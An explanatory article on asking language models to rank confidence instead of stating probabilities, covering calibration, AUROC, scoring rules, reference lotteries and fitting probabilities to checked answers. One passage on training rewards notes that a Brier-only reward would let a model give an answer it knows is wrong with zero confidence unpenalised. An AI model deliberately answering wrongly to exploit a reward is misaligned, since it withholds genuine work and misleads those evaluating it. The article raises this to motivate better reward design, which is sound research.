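# Asking AI systems to rank their confidence instead of stating probabilities

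## What it means to ask a model for an order of confidence

Language models give wrong answers in the same fluent prose as right ones, so people who rely on them want to know which answers to check. They can ask the model to give a probability for each answer, or they can ask for a confidence order, which ranks the answers from most to least likely to be correct without stating probabilities.

Suppose a model answers four questions. It first states a probability for each answer. Then, when asked separately, it only ranks the answers by confidence.

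| Question | Answer | Stated probability | Place in the order | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is the capital of Australia? | Canberra | 0.95 | 1 | Yes |
| When did the Suez Canal open? | 1869 | 0.90 | 2 | Yes |
| When did the Erie Canal open? | 1823 | 0.90 | 3 | No (1825) |
| Which has more inhabitants, Chad or Niger? | Niger | 0.60 | 4 | Yes |

The order separates the two canal dates, which have the same probability. The probabilities show a gap between Niger and the other answers, so someone who checks everything below 0.7 would check only Niger. The order doesn't show where to stop checking, because the model would produce the same list whether it were nearly certain of all four answers or guessing at all four.

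### Calibration and discrimination

The "probability of being correct" describes how good the model's grounds for an answer are. The fact itself, such as the Erie Canal opening in 1825, is not random. If a model gives many answers on grounds about as good as those it has for Niger, and 60% of them are right, 0.60 is the correct number to state. When the model writes that number in its reply, researchers call it verbalised confidence, to distinguish it from confidence they compute from the probabilities the model assigns to each next piece of text.

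Researchers mostly check two properties of a model's stated confidence, calibration and discrimination, which *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) compares. Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and frequencies. If a model is well calibrated, 80% of the answers it gives 80% confidence are right. Discrimination is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, whatever numbers the model uses. The usual measure of discrimination is the AUROC, which is the share of all pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer in which the correct answer has the higher confidence, with ties counting half.

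The example has one wrong answer, the Erie Canal date, and so three pairs of a right and a wrong answer. The stated probabilities put Canberra above the Erie Canal date (1), Suez level with it (½) and Niger below it (0), which gives an AUROC of 1.5/3 = 0.5, no better than chance. The order puts Suez above the Erie Canal date as well, which raises the AUROC to 2/3. Four questions are too few to judge a model, but the example shows how a tie can lower the AUROC.

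A model can be well calibrated without being good at discrimination, and vice versa. *Llamas Know What GPTs Don't Show* (Shrivastava, Liang and Kumar, 2023) describes in a footnote a model that answers a fraction A of questions correctly and states A as its confidence every time. The model is perfectly calibrated, but its stated confidence doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones. In the example, it would say 0.75 four times. Conversely, halving every stated probability ruins calibration but leaves the AUROC unchanged. An order of confidence can be assessed for discrimination but not for calibration, because it contains no probabilities.

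*EarthRecord* (2026) has twelve models answer questions about land change from four decades of satellite records. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol both reach an AUROC of 0.79, which means that their confidence scores separate their own right answers from their wrong ones about equally well. But on correct answers, Opus 5.5's stated confidence averages 0.72, while GPT-6.1 Sol's averages 0.89. Someone who set one confidence threshold for both models would therefore treat them very differently.

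### Scoring rules, and when they are honest

A scoring rule assigns points to a prediction once the outcome is known. *Calibration Scoring Rules for Practical Prediction Training* (Greenberg, 2018) gives the standard definitions. A rule is proper if forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probabilities they believe, and strictly proper if any other report gives them a lower expected score.

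The best-known strictly proper rule is the Brier score, the average squared distance between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better. For the four answers above it comes to

(0.05² + 0.10² + 0.90² + 0.40²) / 4 = (0.0025 + 0.01 + 0.81 + 0.16) / 4 ≈ 0.246.

Nearly all of the penalty comes from the Erie Canal item. Giving all four items 0.75 would have scored better, at 0.1875, even though it doesn't rank them. The Brier score combines calibration and discrimination, and here the gain in calibration outweighs the loss in discrimination.

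ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, chose the Brier score to grade the stated confidence of 15 models precisely because it favours truthful reports. One can check that property in a line of algebra. If an answer has probability p of being right and the model states q, the expected score is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

Only the first term depends on q, and it vanishes when q = p. For Niger, with p = 0.6, the honest report has an expected score of 0.24, while a bluff of 0.9 has a worse one of 0.33. Replacing the squared distance with the plain distance is enough to make the rule improper. An honest report of 0.6 then has an expected score of 0.48, while claiming certainty has 0.40, so exaggerating gives a better score.

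A ranking doesn't include a probability q, so it can't be scored with a rule that squares q. It can instead be scored as a confidence pool, a contest in which the model assigns a different number of points to each answer and earns those points if the answer is correct. The model gets its highest expected score by assigning more points to the answers it is more confident in, so it does best by reporting its honest order.

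### Three different requests

"Rank your answers by confidence" can mean several things. The table shows one of them, ranking answers to different questions. Any number of these answers may be right, so a model could honestly have 0.9 confidence in all four. This request suits someone who has many answers and time to check only some of them.

A model can also rank candidate answers to a single question, say 1823, then 1825, then 1821 for the Erie Canal. Since at most one of these is right, their probabilities cannot add up to more than 1, and the second candidate's probability cannot exceed one half. A version with numbers is already in use. *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé, 2026) describes a prompt that asks for the two likeliest labels with a confidence for each, of which only the higher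 one counts. Without numbers, the list ranks answers to one question but does not allow confidence to be compared across questions, since 1823 could rank first with a probability of 0.9 or 0.35. The natural way to score the list is by the position of the correct answer, which is why this is called ranked-answer scoring.

The simplest request is a choice between two answers. In *Language Models Prefer What They Know*, Shrivastava, Kumar and Liang (2025) showed a model two questions with its own answers and asked, "Which question are you more confident in answering correctly?" Ranking a longer list this way takes many comparisons. Four answers make six pairs, but 250 answers make 31,125, so the researchers matched each question with a limited number of others and computed a ranking from the results. The choices may also be circular, with the model more confident in A than B, in B than C, and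 in C than A. Asking for a single ranked list keeps such a contradiction out of the response, but the model's underlying judgments may still be inconsistent.

### Why researchers turned to orders

The case for asking models to rank their confidence rests largely on how they use numbers. Shrivastava and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-4 for an answer and a confidence between 0 and 1 on up to 250 questions from each of 12 multiple-choice datasets. It gave a confidence of exactly 0.9 on half of the questions, and its AUROC averaged 0.65. The researchers tried 24 prompts, including some that asked for words such as "not sure" instead of a number, and the wording made very little difference.

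One of their experiments shows that the answers GPT-4 rated at 0.9 differed in how likely they were to be right. They mixed GPT-4's stated confidence with a probability from another model, Llama 2, and found that even a weight of 0.001 on Llama 2 worked well. A weight that small can do almost nothing but break ties, because it cannot reverse the order of two answers that GPT-4 had placed 0.05 apart. The information that separated the tied answers came from Llama 2, so the experiment doesn't show whether GPT-4 could have supplied it if asked differently.

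In their 2025 proposal to compare questions in pairs, Shrivastava and colleagues suggest that models have seen few clear examples of how to put a number on confidence, and so struggle to tell 85% from 90%. Asking a model which of two questions it is surer about calls for a simpler judgement and gives it a point of comparison. They draw a parallel with human annotators, who more often pick the better of two texts than grade each alone. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) had already reported that models judge one of their own answers better after seeing many of their other attempts at the same question. In the 2025 experiment, the pairwise method beat stated confidence by a modest margin on average.

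As of early 2026, newer models still showed the bunching seen in GPT-4. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, gave six models about 3,100 questions on general knowledge, school mathematics and common misconceptions, and asked them to state their confidence as a whole number from 0 to 100.

| Model | Commonest value | Its share of answers | Share of the top three values | Distinct values used | AUROC |
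|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 95 | 42.1% | 85.3% | 21 | 0.88 |
| LLaMA-4-Maverick | 90 | 35.6% | 78.2% | 28 | 0.84 |
| Qwen3-235B | 95 | 51.2% | 88.6% | 19 | 0.82 |
| LLaMA-4-Scout | 90 | 38.9% | 81.5% | 24 | 0.80 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100 | 68.4% | 92.1% | 17 | 0.79 |
| Qwen3-30B | 100 | 55.8% | 90.3% | 15 | 0.74 |

Easy questions don't explain the clustering near the top of the scale, since Gemini 3.1 Pro was right on only 79% of the answers to which it gave 100. When Dai and Wang raised the bottom of the scale to 60, the models' scores still clustered near the top, which looks more like a tendency to produce certain numbers than a measurement of confidence. The last column somewhat weakens the case for asking for an order instead. GPT-5.2 reached an AUROC of 0.88, which is good, even though three values covered 85% of its answers. Coarse numbers therefore still give a usable order,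 but they don't rank the answers that share a number.

For models released since then, the evidence is patchier. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) ran 41 finance questions three times each. GPT-5.6-sol gave all 123 of its answers a confidence between 90 and 100, and Claude Fable 5 did so for 97. In *EarthRecord*, Gemini 3 Flash stated at least 0.9 in 89.1% of its runs, GPT-6.1 Sol in 54.6% and Claude Opus 5.5 in 1.9%. Opus 5.5 has moved away from the top of the scale, arguably too far, since it was right in 79% of the runs to which it gave less than 0.7. These figures don't show which exact values the models gave, because a band can hold many different values or a single one repeated. The evidence on exact values is only a hint from *Decision and System One models in rheumatology* (2026), which reports that GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6 Sol often give probabilities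 exactly on the edge of a bin, one of the intervals into which researchers sort probabilities to check calibration. Those edges are usually round numbers. The newest models still seem to favor round numbers, but how often they state confidence near the top of the scale now varies a great deal from one to another.

When a model uses only a few confidence values, users have few cut-offs to choose from. Merdjanovska and colleagues had Qwen3-32B label sentences from film reviews as positive or negative and give a confidence for each. It used eight distinct values, and more than half of its answers got exactly 95%. Discarding the least confident 23.6% of answers left the rest 97.9% accurate. To reach 98%, a user had to discard 39.7%, because there was no threshold in between.

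To fix this, they averaged over the probabilities that the model assigned to each possible digit of its confidence, rather than asking for a ranking. This increased the number of values from eight to 630 and cut the discarded share to 28.1%. Where those probabilities are available, this method takes less computation than a long series of comparisons. Many commercial models do not expose them, and the case for asking for an order is stronger there.

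A model's probabilities can also be wrong when they aren't bunched together. *General Decision Models* (2026) tested models that return a probability for each option, using problems where the correct distribution is known. The models were good at picking the most likely outcome but overstated its probability. This error doesn't matter to a user who needs only the top choice, but it affects any result that depends on averaging the probabilities or setting a threshold on them.

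### What an incentive is for a model

Scoring rules come from work on human forecasters, who may care about points, prizes or reputation. The idea also applies to models, whether or not they want anything. In reinforcement learning, the training program gives each of a model's outputs a score, called a reward, and adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring outputs more probable. Training therefore pushes the model towards the reports that score highest. A test score doesn't change the model, but developers use test results to choose models and training methods, which favors the same reports more slowly.

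A scoring scheme is incentive-compatible if the honest report, the one that matches the model's actual chances of being right, has the highest expected score. This is a property of the formula, so one can prove it without running a model, as with the Brier score above.

The proof also covers only the honesty of the confidence report, not the quality of the answer. If the training reward is the Brier score alone, a model that is 60% sure of its best answer has an expected penalty of 0.24 when it reports that confidence honestly. If it instead gives an answer it knows to be wrong and states a confidence of 0, it receives no penalty. Both confidence reports are honest, but the second answer is a deliberate failure. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, therefore require a reward to encourage both honest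 confidence reports and answers that are more likely to be right.

Even a reward that meets both conditions determines only where the maximum lies. Training may stop short of it, and then the shape of the reward around the maximum matters. One of the rewards that Tan and colleagues study gives c for a right answer stated with confidence c, and c + ln(1 − c) for a wrong one. If the true probability is 0.6, the expected reward is highest at c = 0.6. Stating 0.8 lowers it by about 0.077, while stating 0.4 lowers it by only about 0.038. Under the Brier score, either error lowers it by 0.04. A partly trained model therefore loses more under the first reward by overstating its confidence than by understating it, which a proof that honesty is optimal does not reveal. Tan and colleagues trained models on text and mathematics questions with a range of such rewards, some of which penalise overconfidence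 more and some underconfidence. The trained models tended to lean towards the error that was penalised less, which would not have happened if every run had reached its maximum.

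## What an order reveals, and how to recover probabilities from it

Suppose a strong model and a weak model answer the same four questions and rank their answers in the same order of confidence. The strong model's answers have probabilities of 0.95, 0.90, 0.85 and 0.80 of being right, and the weak model's have probabilities of 0.60, 0.40, 0.20 and 0.05. Someone who sees only the rankings cannot tell the models apart.

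### When an order is enough

A reviewer who has time to check only one answer from each model should check the lowest-ranked one, because it is the most likely to be wrong. The same reasoning applies to any fixed number of checks. If p is an answer's probability of being right, the expected number of errors caught is the sum of 1 − p over the checked answers, which is largest when the reviewer works up from the bottom of the list.

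Suppose the reviewer instead follows the rule "review below 0.7". The reviewer would then check none of the strong model's answers and all four of the weak model's. Without any checks, the strong model's list contains 0.05 + 0.10 + 0.15 + 0.20 = 0.5 errors on average, and the weak model's contains 0.40 + 0.60 + 0.80 + 0.95 = 2.75. The two orders are identical, so the reviewer can't apply the rule from the orders alone.

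A threshold like 0.7 depends on the costs of checking and of missing an error. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, use a model in which acting has an immediate cost and wrongly failing to act has a larger cost later. For a reviewer, a check costs C, a missed error costs L, and p is the probability that the answer is correct. If checks always catch errors, checking is worthwhile when (1 − p)L is greater than C, or equivalently when p is below 1 − C/L. The rule "review below 0.7" is therefore right when a check costs 30% as much as a missed error.

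If a missed error counts as a loss of 1 and each check as a loss of 0.3, checking all four answers gives a loss of 1.2. For the strong model, that is 0.7 more than the expected loss of 0.5 from checking nothing. For the weak model, checking nothing gives an expected loss of 2.75, which is 1.55 more than checking everything. A reviewer who has only the orders must treat the two lists alike, and checking one, two or three answers from each is worse than the best choice for either model.

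Flores and colleagues distinguish decisions made under a shared quota from decisions made independently. A hospital with limited intensive-care beds has to compare patients, so it needs a good ranking, and AUROC is a reasonable measure when the number of beds varies. A doctor who decides on each patient separately needs probabilities, and the researchers recommend evaluating these with the Brier score or a similar rule when the exact threshold is uncertain. They used a language model to review 2,610 papers from three 2024 machine-learning conferences. At two of the conferences, more than half the papers used plain accuracy, which treats both kinds of error as equally bad. Fewer than 15% used the Brier score.

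Even with a fixed budget, a reviewer needs probabilities if some errors matter more than others. Suppose the reviewer can check either a drug dose, where an error causes a loss of 10, or a date, where it causes a loss of 1. If the dose has probability 0.95 of being right and the date 0.60, the expected losses are 0.5 and 0.4, so the dose is the better one to check even though it ranks higher in confidence. If the dose has probability 0.97 instead, the confidence order stays the same, but the dose's expected loss falls to 0.3 and the date becomes the better one to check.

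### Calibration and the best order

Calibrated probabilities can also be useless for ranking, as with the model that always states its average accuracy. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*, split an average score such as the Brier score into three parts:

score = miscalibration − discrimination + uncertainty.

Uncertainty depends only on the model's accuracy, a, and for the Brier score it equals a(1 − a). A model that is right 70% of the time and assigns 0.7 to every answer has zero miscalibration and zero discrimination, so its score equals the uncertainty, 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21.

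Luo, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* that calibration is neither sufficient nor necessary for selective prediction, in which a model answers only the questions it is most confident about and passes on the rest. Selective prediction requires only that right answers rank above wrong ones in confidence, whatever the numbers are.

In their experiments, the better-calibrated model was worse at selective prediction. They trained copies of the model Qwen2.5-7B on questions that require combining several facts, rewarding one copy for calibrated confidence and another for a good confidence order. They measured calibration by the expected calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy after sorting answers into bins. They measured selective prediction by AURC, the error rate among the most confident answers, averaged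 over every possible cut-off. Lower is better for both. On questions like those used in training, the copy rewarded for calibration had a calibration error of 0.05 and an AURC of 0.51. The copy rewarded for its order had a much higher calibration error, 0.24, but a better AURC, 0.44.

AURC also falls when a model gets more answers right. To separate the two effects, Luo and colleagues looked at the questions that the trained copies all got right or all got wrong. On those, the copy rewarded for its order gave right answers 0.37 more confidence on average than wrong ones, and the copy rewarded for calibration gave them only 0.06 more.

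The claim holds up so far, but it depends on what calibration means. Suppose there are 80 answers. Forty are easy, each with a 0.9 probability of being right, and 40 are hard, each with a 0.5 probability. A user keeps the 40 with the highest stated confidence, breaking ties at random.

| Stated confidence | Calibrated? | Expected right answers among the 40 kept |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 for easy answers, 0.5 for hard ones | Yes | 36 |
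| 0.8 for a group of 30 easy and 10 hard answers, 0.6 for the others | Yes | 32 |
| 0.7 for every answer | Yes | 28 |
| 0.3 for easy answers, 0.2 for hard ones | No | 36 |

In three of the rows the stated numbers match the frequencies exactly, but the user gets anywhere from 28 to 36 right answers, so numbers that are calibrated on average can still put the answers in a poor order. The last row has a good order without calibration. Stating the true probability for each answer, however, gives the best order available. The expected number of right answers among those kept is the sum of their probabilities, and keeping the answers with the largest probabilities maximizes that sum, however many answers the user keeps.

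Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, define a model's ranking error this way, as the average probability of being right among the answers the best order would keep, minus the same average among the answers the model's order keeps. In the table, this error is 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 0, from top to bottom.

They also describe a stricter standard, an order that puts every right answer above every wrong one. About 56 of the 80 answers are right, so such an order would fill all 40 places with right answers. Ordering by the true probabilities would put only about 36 right answers there, because some answers with probability 0.9 turn out wrong by chance. Luo and colleagues use this stricter standard when they write that calibration and selection agree perfectly only if every right answer gets confidence 1 and every wrong one gets 0. Calibration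 and selection already agree, judged by what anyone could know beforehand, when each answer's confidence is its own true probability. Those probabilities are hard to find, and a calibration measure that averages over groups doesn't show whether a model has found them.

Rescaling a model's confidences cannot correct their order. Temperature scaling, a common way to calibrate a model, spreads the confidences out or moves them closer together, but leaves them in the same order. Luo and colleagues applied it to a copy of Qwen2.5-7B that had been trained with rewards only for right answers, and tested it on a set of medical exam questions. The rescaled confidences ranged only from 0.38 to 0.62. The most confident answers were 66.6% accurate both before and after rescaling, because they were the same answers. Rabanser and Papernot found that the calibration methods that improved the order used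 more information about each question.

### A rank depends on the batch

An answer with probability 0.80 ranks last on the strong model's list but would rank first on the weak model's. A fixed rule such as "check everything below third place" therefore applies a different probability cutoff to each batch of questions.

The same problem appears when someone combines two lists. There are 70 ways to merge two ordered lists of four answers into one list of eight, and the separate orders don't show which is right. A reviewer who can check only two of the eight answers might reasonably check the last one in each list, which catches 0.20 + 0.95 = 1.15 errors on average. With the probabilities, the reviewer would instead check the weak model's last two answers and catch 0.95 + 0.80 = 1.75.

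Knowing the average accuracy helps a little. If four probabilities average 0.5, they sum to 2, so the top answer has a probability of at least 0.5 and the bottom one at most 0.5. The third can have at most 2/3, since the two above it are at least as likely to be right. These limits are too loose for most rules. For example, the top answer's probability could be anywhere from 0.5 to 1, so we couldn't tell whether it passes a threshold of 0.7.

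A more effective remedy is to include items of known probability in every batch, so that the system ranks each answer against fixed reference points.

### Ranking answers among lotteries

Decision analysts have long used reference lotteries, which are gambles with a known chance of winning, to find out what probability a person gives to an event. *Probability Encoding in Decision Analysis* (Spetzler and Staël Von Holstein, 1975) describes how a group at Stanford Research Institute turned expert judgements into numbers. A standard version of the lottery offers a choice between winning $10,000 if a tossed thumbtack lands point up and winning $10,000 if a wheel numbered from 1 to 100 stops between 1 and 50. Someone who picks the thumbtack thinks it has more than a 50% chance of landing point up. The analyst then changes the winning range on the wheel until the person finds the two offers equally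 good.

The bet and the lottery have to offer the same prize. If winning is worth u and losing is worth 0, a bet on an event with probability p is worth pu and a lottery with chance r is worth ru. The bet is better exactly when p is greater than r, whatever u is, so a person's dislike of risk doesn't affect the choice. If the prizes were unequal or the person could lose something, the choice would also depend on their attitude to risk.

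Experimental economists put the whole series of choices on one page. *PJ's Elicitation Toolbox*, a collection of ready-made screens for experiments, includes a list in which every row offers a choice between $10 if an event happens and $10 with probability p%, with p rising from 0 to 100. In the version by the economists Healy and Kagel, participants give the row where they switch from the event to the lottery, and the experimenters pay out one row chosen at random. Because any row may count, participants do best to choose honestly in all of them.

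For a language model, one can put the lotteries straight into the confidence order. Take five, with chances of 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90%. If the weak model ranks everything honestly, it produces this list:

90% lottery, 70% lottery, **answer 1**, 50% lottery, **answer 2**, 30% lottery, **answer 3**, 10% lottery, **answer 4**.

The first answer's probability must be between 50 and 70%, the second's between 30 and 50%, the third's between 10 and 30%, and the fourth's below 10%. Adding up the lower and upper limits gives between 0.9 and 1.6 right answers, or 2.4 to 3.1 errors, a range that includes the true figure of 2.75. The strong model would rank all four of its answers above the 70% lottery. The rule "review below 0.7" becomes "review everything ranked below the 70% lottery", which requires only that one lottery.

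Using more lotteries narrows the range for each probability. Nineteen lotteries, spaced five percentage points apart, narrow it to five points. If one can ask about the same answer repeatedly, each comparison can halve the remaining range, so seven comparisons locate a probability to within one percentage point. The incentive to be honest also remains. If a winning lottery earns the points placed on it, as a right answer does, a model gains nothing by misplacing the lottery.

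In *Rethinking Prospect Theory for LLMs*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) used such choices to find out what language models take words like "likely" and "doubtful" to mean. They had models choose between a p% chance of a prize and a chance of the same prize described only in words, repeated each choice many times, and looked for the p at which the model picked each option half the time. If a model took the numerical lottery in 40 of 100 trials at 60% and in 70 of 100 trials at 70%, a straight line between those points would put that p at about 63%.

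The same researchers also tested how models respond to numerical lotteries with different prizes. They fitted the models' choices with prospect theory, a description of human decisions in which people overweight or underweight stated chances. The fit was too poor to use for two of the seven models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B. It was acceptable for Gemini 2.5 Flash, where the fitted curve gives a stated chance of 90% a weight of about 0.84 and one of 10% a weight of about 0.14. If a model distorted its own confidence in the same way, the two distortions would cancel and the ranking would be unaffected. If it distorted only the stated chances, an answer with probability 0.86 would rank above the 90% lottery, and the brackets would be wrong.

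Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested whether models' choices were consistent with one another. They gave nine models 500 cases in each of three fields: screening patients for kidney disease, spotting the hidden enemy in transcripts of the party game Werewolf, and predicting the results of social-science experiments. For each case they asked for a probability and a series of decisions. They presented the same decision in three ways: as a probability threshold, as a pair of penalties for the two kinds of error, and as a bet. For example, a bet that wins two points or loses one is worth taking when the probability of winning is above one third. They used thresholds of 33, 20, 10 and 5%.

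The weaker models often needed more confidence to act when the choice was a bet than when it was a threshold. This difference largely disappeared in GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest model shown. Smolin and Wilder point out that risk aversion could explain the effect, since the models could lose points on the bets. A reference lottery with an equal prize avoids that particular problem.

Another of their results weakens the case for lotteries. In the best models, a single stated probability predicted the other responses more than 90% as well as all the remaining responses combined. For such models, ranking lotteries may add little to asking for a number. However, the test mostly measured how well the number ordered cases, so a badly calibrated number could still pass. The questions were also about events in the world, not about whether the model's own answers were right.

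Their study also gives a reason to put the answers and lotteries in one list. When Smolin and Wilder had Gemma 12B and DeepSeek 3.2 reason about the same case several times, about half the variation in the models' stated probabilities came from differences in the reasoning they had written. A model asked about each lottery in a separate conversation may therefore reach a different level of confidence each time. If it ranks the whole list in a single reply, it at least compares every item after the same reasoning.

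### When comparisons alone fix a probability

Reference lotteries are a small version of an idea that the statistician Leonard Savage used to define probability. Savage began with comparisons between events and asked when they determine numerical probabilities. *Better Foundations for Subjective Probability* (2023) lays out the reasoning. Suppose that for every whole number n, one can divide the possibilities into n equally likely events, like the tickets of a fair lottery. To measure an event's probability, find the largest number of tickets whose combined chance of winning is less than the chance of the event, and divide by n. If the event is more likely than a win with 63 of 100 tickets, but not more likely than a win with 64, its probability is between 0.63 and 0.64. As n grows, the range shrinks to a single number.

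One can read this as a way to measure a degree of belief that a person already has, or as a statement of what it takes to have a numerical degree of belief at all. The second reading may suit language models better, since it requires only consistent comparisons.

Savage's method needs an unlimited supply of equally likely tickets. In the 1930s, the Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti had already asked what comparisons could establish without them, when there are only finitely many outcomes. There are also practical reasons to study comparisons. *Probing the Quantitative-Qualitative Divide in Probabilistic Reasoning* (Ibeling, Icard and colleagues, 2023) cites the view that people can make comparisons directly but not numerical judgements, and notes that comparisons also seem more stable over time.

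De Finetti proposed a few conditions on an order that covers single outcomes and all their combinations. It must compare every pair of events without cycles, no event may be less likely than an impossible one, and a certain event must be more likely than an impossible one. The main condition is that adding the same outcome to two events must not change which is more likely. If "1825" is a more likely date for the opening of the Erie Canal than "1823", then "1825 or 1821" must be more likely than "1823 or 1821".

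As *Belief as Willingness to Bet* (2014) recounts, de Finetti conjectured that any order meeting these conditions fits some assignment of probabilities. In 1959 Charles Kraft, John Pratt and Abraham Seidenberg found one that doesn't. It uses five outcomes, and one can rebuild it from ordinary weights. Let a, b, c, d and e be five candidate answers, exactly one of which is right, with weights 1, 1.8, 3, 3.9 and 5.8. Dividing by their sum, 15.5, would turn the weights into probabilities. Four of the resulting comparisons are close:

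| Less likely | More likely | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| d | a or c | 3.9 < 4.0 |
| b or c | a or d | 4.8 < 4.9 |
| a or e | c or d | 6.8 < 6.9 |
| b or e | a, c or d | 7.6 < 7.9 |

Reversing only the last comparison makes "a, c or d" less likely than "b or e". No other combination has a weight between 7.6 and 7.9, so these two can swap places without changing the rest of the order. The addition condition still holds because the two combinations share no answers and together contain all five, so no answer can be added to both or removed from both.

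But no probabilities fit the new order. The less likely sides of the four comparisons are d, then b and c, then a and e, then a, c and d. Together they include a, c and d twice each, and b and e once each. The more likely sides are a and c, then a and d, then c and d, then b and e, which add up to the same total. Probabilities that fit the order would have to give the less likely sides a smaller total.

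Ruling out every such case requires a stronger condition. If two lists of events contain each outcome the same number of times, the events in one list cannot all be ranked less likely than their partners in the other. Kraft, Pratt and Seidenberg, and later Dana Scott, showed that an order over finitely many outcomes fits some set of probabilities if it meets the basic requirements and satisfies this condition for lists of every length. Ibeling and colleagues proved that no finite set of axioms can capture all the valid reasoning about such comparisons.

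An order can be consistent with a set of probabilities without determining them. With two possible answers, ranking one above the other shows only that its probability is above 0.5. With more candidates, comparing the top one with all the others combined shows whether its probability is above 0.5, just as comparing it with a 50% lottery would. Comparisons among combinations of answers narrow the probabilities down, but with finitely many outcomes they usually leave a range.

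An ordinary confidence order constrains the probabilities far less, because it ranks only single answers to separate questions. Evenly spaced probabilities will always fit such an order, as will many others, so nobody can recover the model's own probabilities from it without adding something like comparisons with lotteries.

### Fitting probabilities to checked answers

Lotteries reveal the confidence a model acts on, so if the model is overconfident, the probabilities they yield will be too high. Someone has to check some of the model's answers to find out how often they are right.

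Suppose a model ranks ten answers and a reviewer checks them all. Writing 1 for right and 0 for wrong, from most to least confident, the results are

1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0.

If the order is any good, the probability of being right should never rise as one goes down the list. Isotonic regression finds the numbers that obey this rule and lie closest to the results, measured by squared distance. The method works down the list and averages neighbours wherever a later value is higher than an earlier one:

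1. The first two results are both 1 and can stay.
2. The third is 0 and the fourth is 1, which breaks the rule, so both become 1/2.
3. The fifth is 1, which is higher than 1/2, so it joins the group. Two of the three answers are right, and each gets 2/3.
4. The sixth is 0 and the seventh is 1, so both become 1/2. That is below 2/3, so the groups stay separate.
5. The last three are all 0 and can stay.

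The fitted probabilities are 1, 1, 2/3, 2/3, 2/3, 1/2, 1/2, 0, 0, 0. Dimitriadis and colleagues use the same method to estimate how often events occur after a given forecast, partly because it doesn't require choosing bins. The method also gives the parts of their decomposition. Half the answers are right, so uncertainty is 0.25. The fitted probabilities have a Brier score of about 0.117, and subtracting this from the uncertainty gives 0.133, which is the discrimination in the order.

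Ten answers are far too few to trust the fitted probabilities. The method gives the top two answers a probability of 1 because both were right, but two answers would both be right one time in twenty even if each had only a 0.22 probability of being right. The three zeros at the bottom are also uncertain, since three answers would all be wrong one time in twenty if each had a 0.63 probability of being right. Twenty right answers in a row would be much better evidence, because that would happen one time in twenty if each had a 0.86 probability of being right.

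Stating 0 or 1 is especially risky under the logarithmic score, another strictly proper rule, because the penalty is infinite if the forecast is wrong. Dimitriadis and colleagues describe a comparison of solar-flare forecasts in which the Korean Space Weather Agency's forecasts had an infinite average score. A user who fits probabilities to a small sample should move extreme values away from 0 and 1.

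The fitted numbers also contain ties that the order did not. On these ten answers, the ties raise the AUROC from 0.84 to 0.90, because the method gives the same number to exactly those answers that were in the wrong order. The gain comes from fitting and judging the numbers on the same results, so there is no reason to expect it on new answers.

To apply the fit to a new answer, the model can rank it together with the ten answers the reviewer has checked. Its rank in a new batch isn't enough, because that doesn't show where it belongs among the checked answers. If it comes between the fifth and the sixth, its probability is roughly 1/2 to 2/3. The checked answers then serve as reference lotteries, with odds estimated from experience. With many answers, a more practical method is to turn comparisons into scores on a common scale, for instance with the Bradley-Terry model, and fit the probabilities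 to those scores.

Isotonic regression can create ties in an order but can't otherwise improve it. *Improved Confidence Estimates for Black-Box Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method that can improve the order by combining existing confidence scores with the model's record on similar questions that someone has already checked. If a model has often been wrong about canal dates, the method can move a new canal date below answers that the model ranked lower.

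A user who wants only a cut-off, not a probability for every answer, still needs enough checked answers near it. Luo and colleagues looked for thresholds that would give 75% accuracy on medical exam questions. For the copy of the model rewarded for calibration, they chose 0.95, which gave 81.0% accuracy on the 1,272 questions used to choose it. On 1,273 new questions from the same exams, accuracy fell to 72.2%, below the target. But the threshold kept only 1.7% of the answers in the first set (about 17 right out of 21) and 1.4% in the second (about 13 right out of 18). If one more of those 18 answers had been right, accuracy would have met the target, so the miss is very little evidence against the method. A strict cut-off may leave few answers to judge it by, even in a test of more than a thousand questions.

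### When the questions get harder

Probabilities fitted to checked answers stay accurate only while new questions resemble the ones that were checked. Flores and colleagues explicitly assume this in their analysis, where the share of cases that call for action is the same in testing and in use.

Suppose the strong model moves to harder questions, which halve the odds of being right for every answer. Its four probabilities fall from 0.95, 0.90, 0.85 and 0.80 to about 0.90, 0.82, 0.74 and 0.67. The order stays the same, so a reviewer with a fixed budget can still use it. But the expected number of errors rises from 0.5 to about 0.87, and the last answer falls below 0.7, though a reviewer who relies on the old fit would let it through.

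A change in difficulty can also be uneven. If only the questions in one subject become harder, answers in that subject may be ranked above others that they should now fall below, so the order is wrong too. Rabanser and Papernot treat such changes in the data as a separate source of loss that remains after other problems are fixed. In the experiments of Luo and colleagues, the copy rewarded for calibration had a calibration error of 0.05 on familiar kinds of question and 0.23 on unfamiliar ones. On the unfamiliar questions it was better calibrated than the original model, which had an error of 0.40, but slightly worse at selective prediction, with an AURC of 0.46 compared with 0.44.

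A 70% reference lottery pays out 70% of the time whatever the questions are, so these lotteries don't go out of date in the same way. They help if the model ranks more of its answers below the lotteries when the new questions are harder. If it doesn't, the brackets will be as wrong as the old fit.

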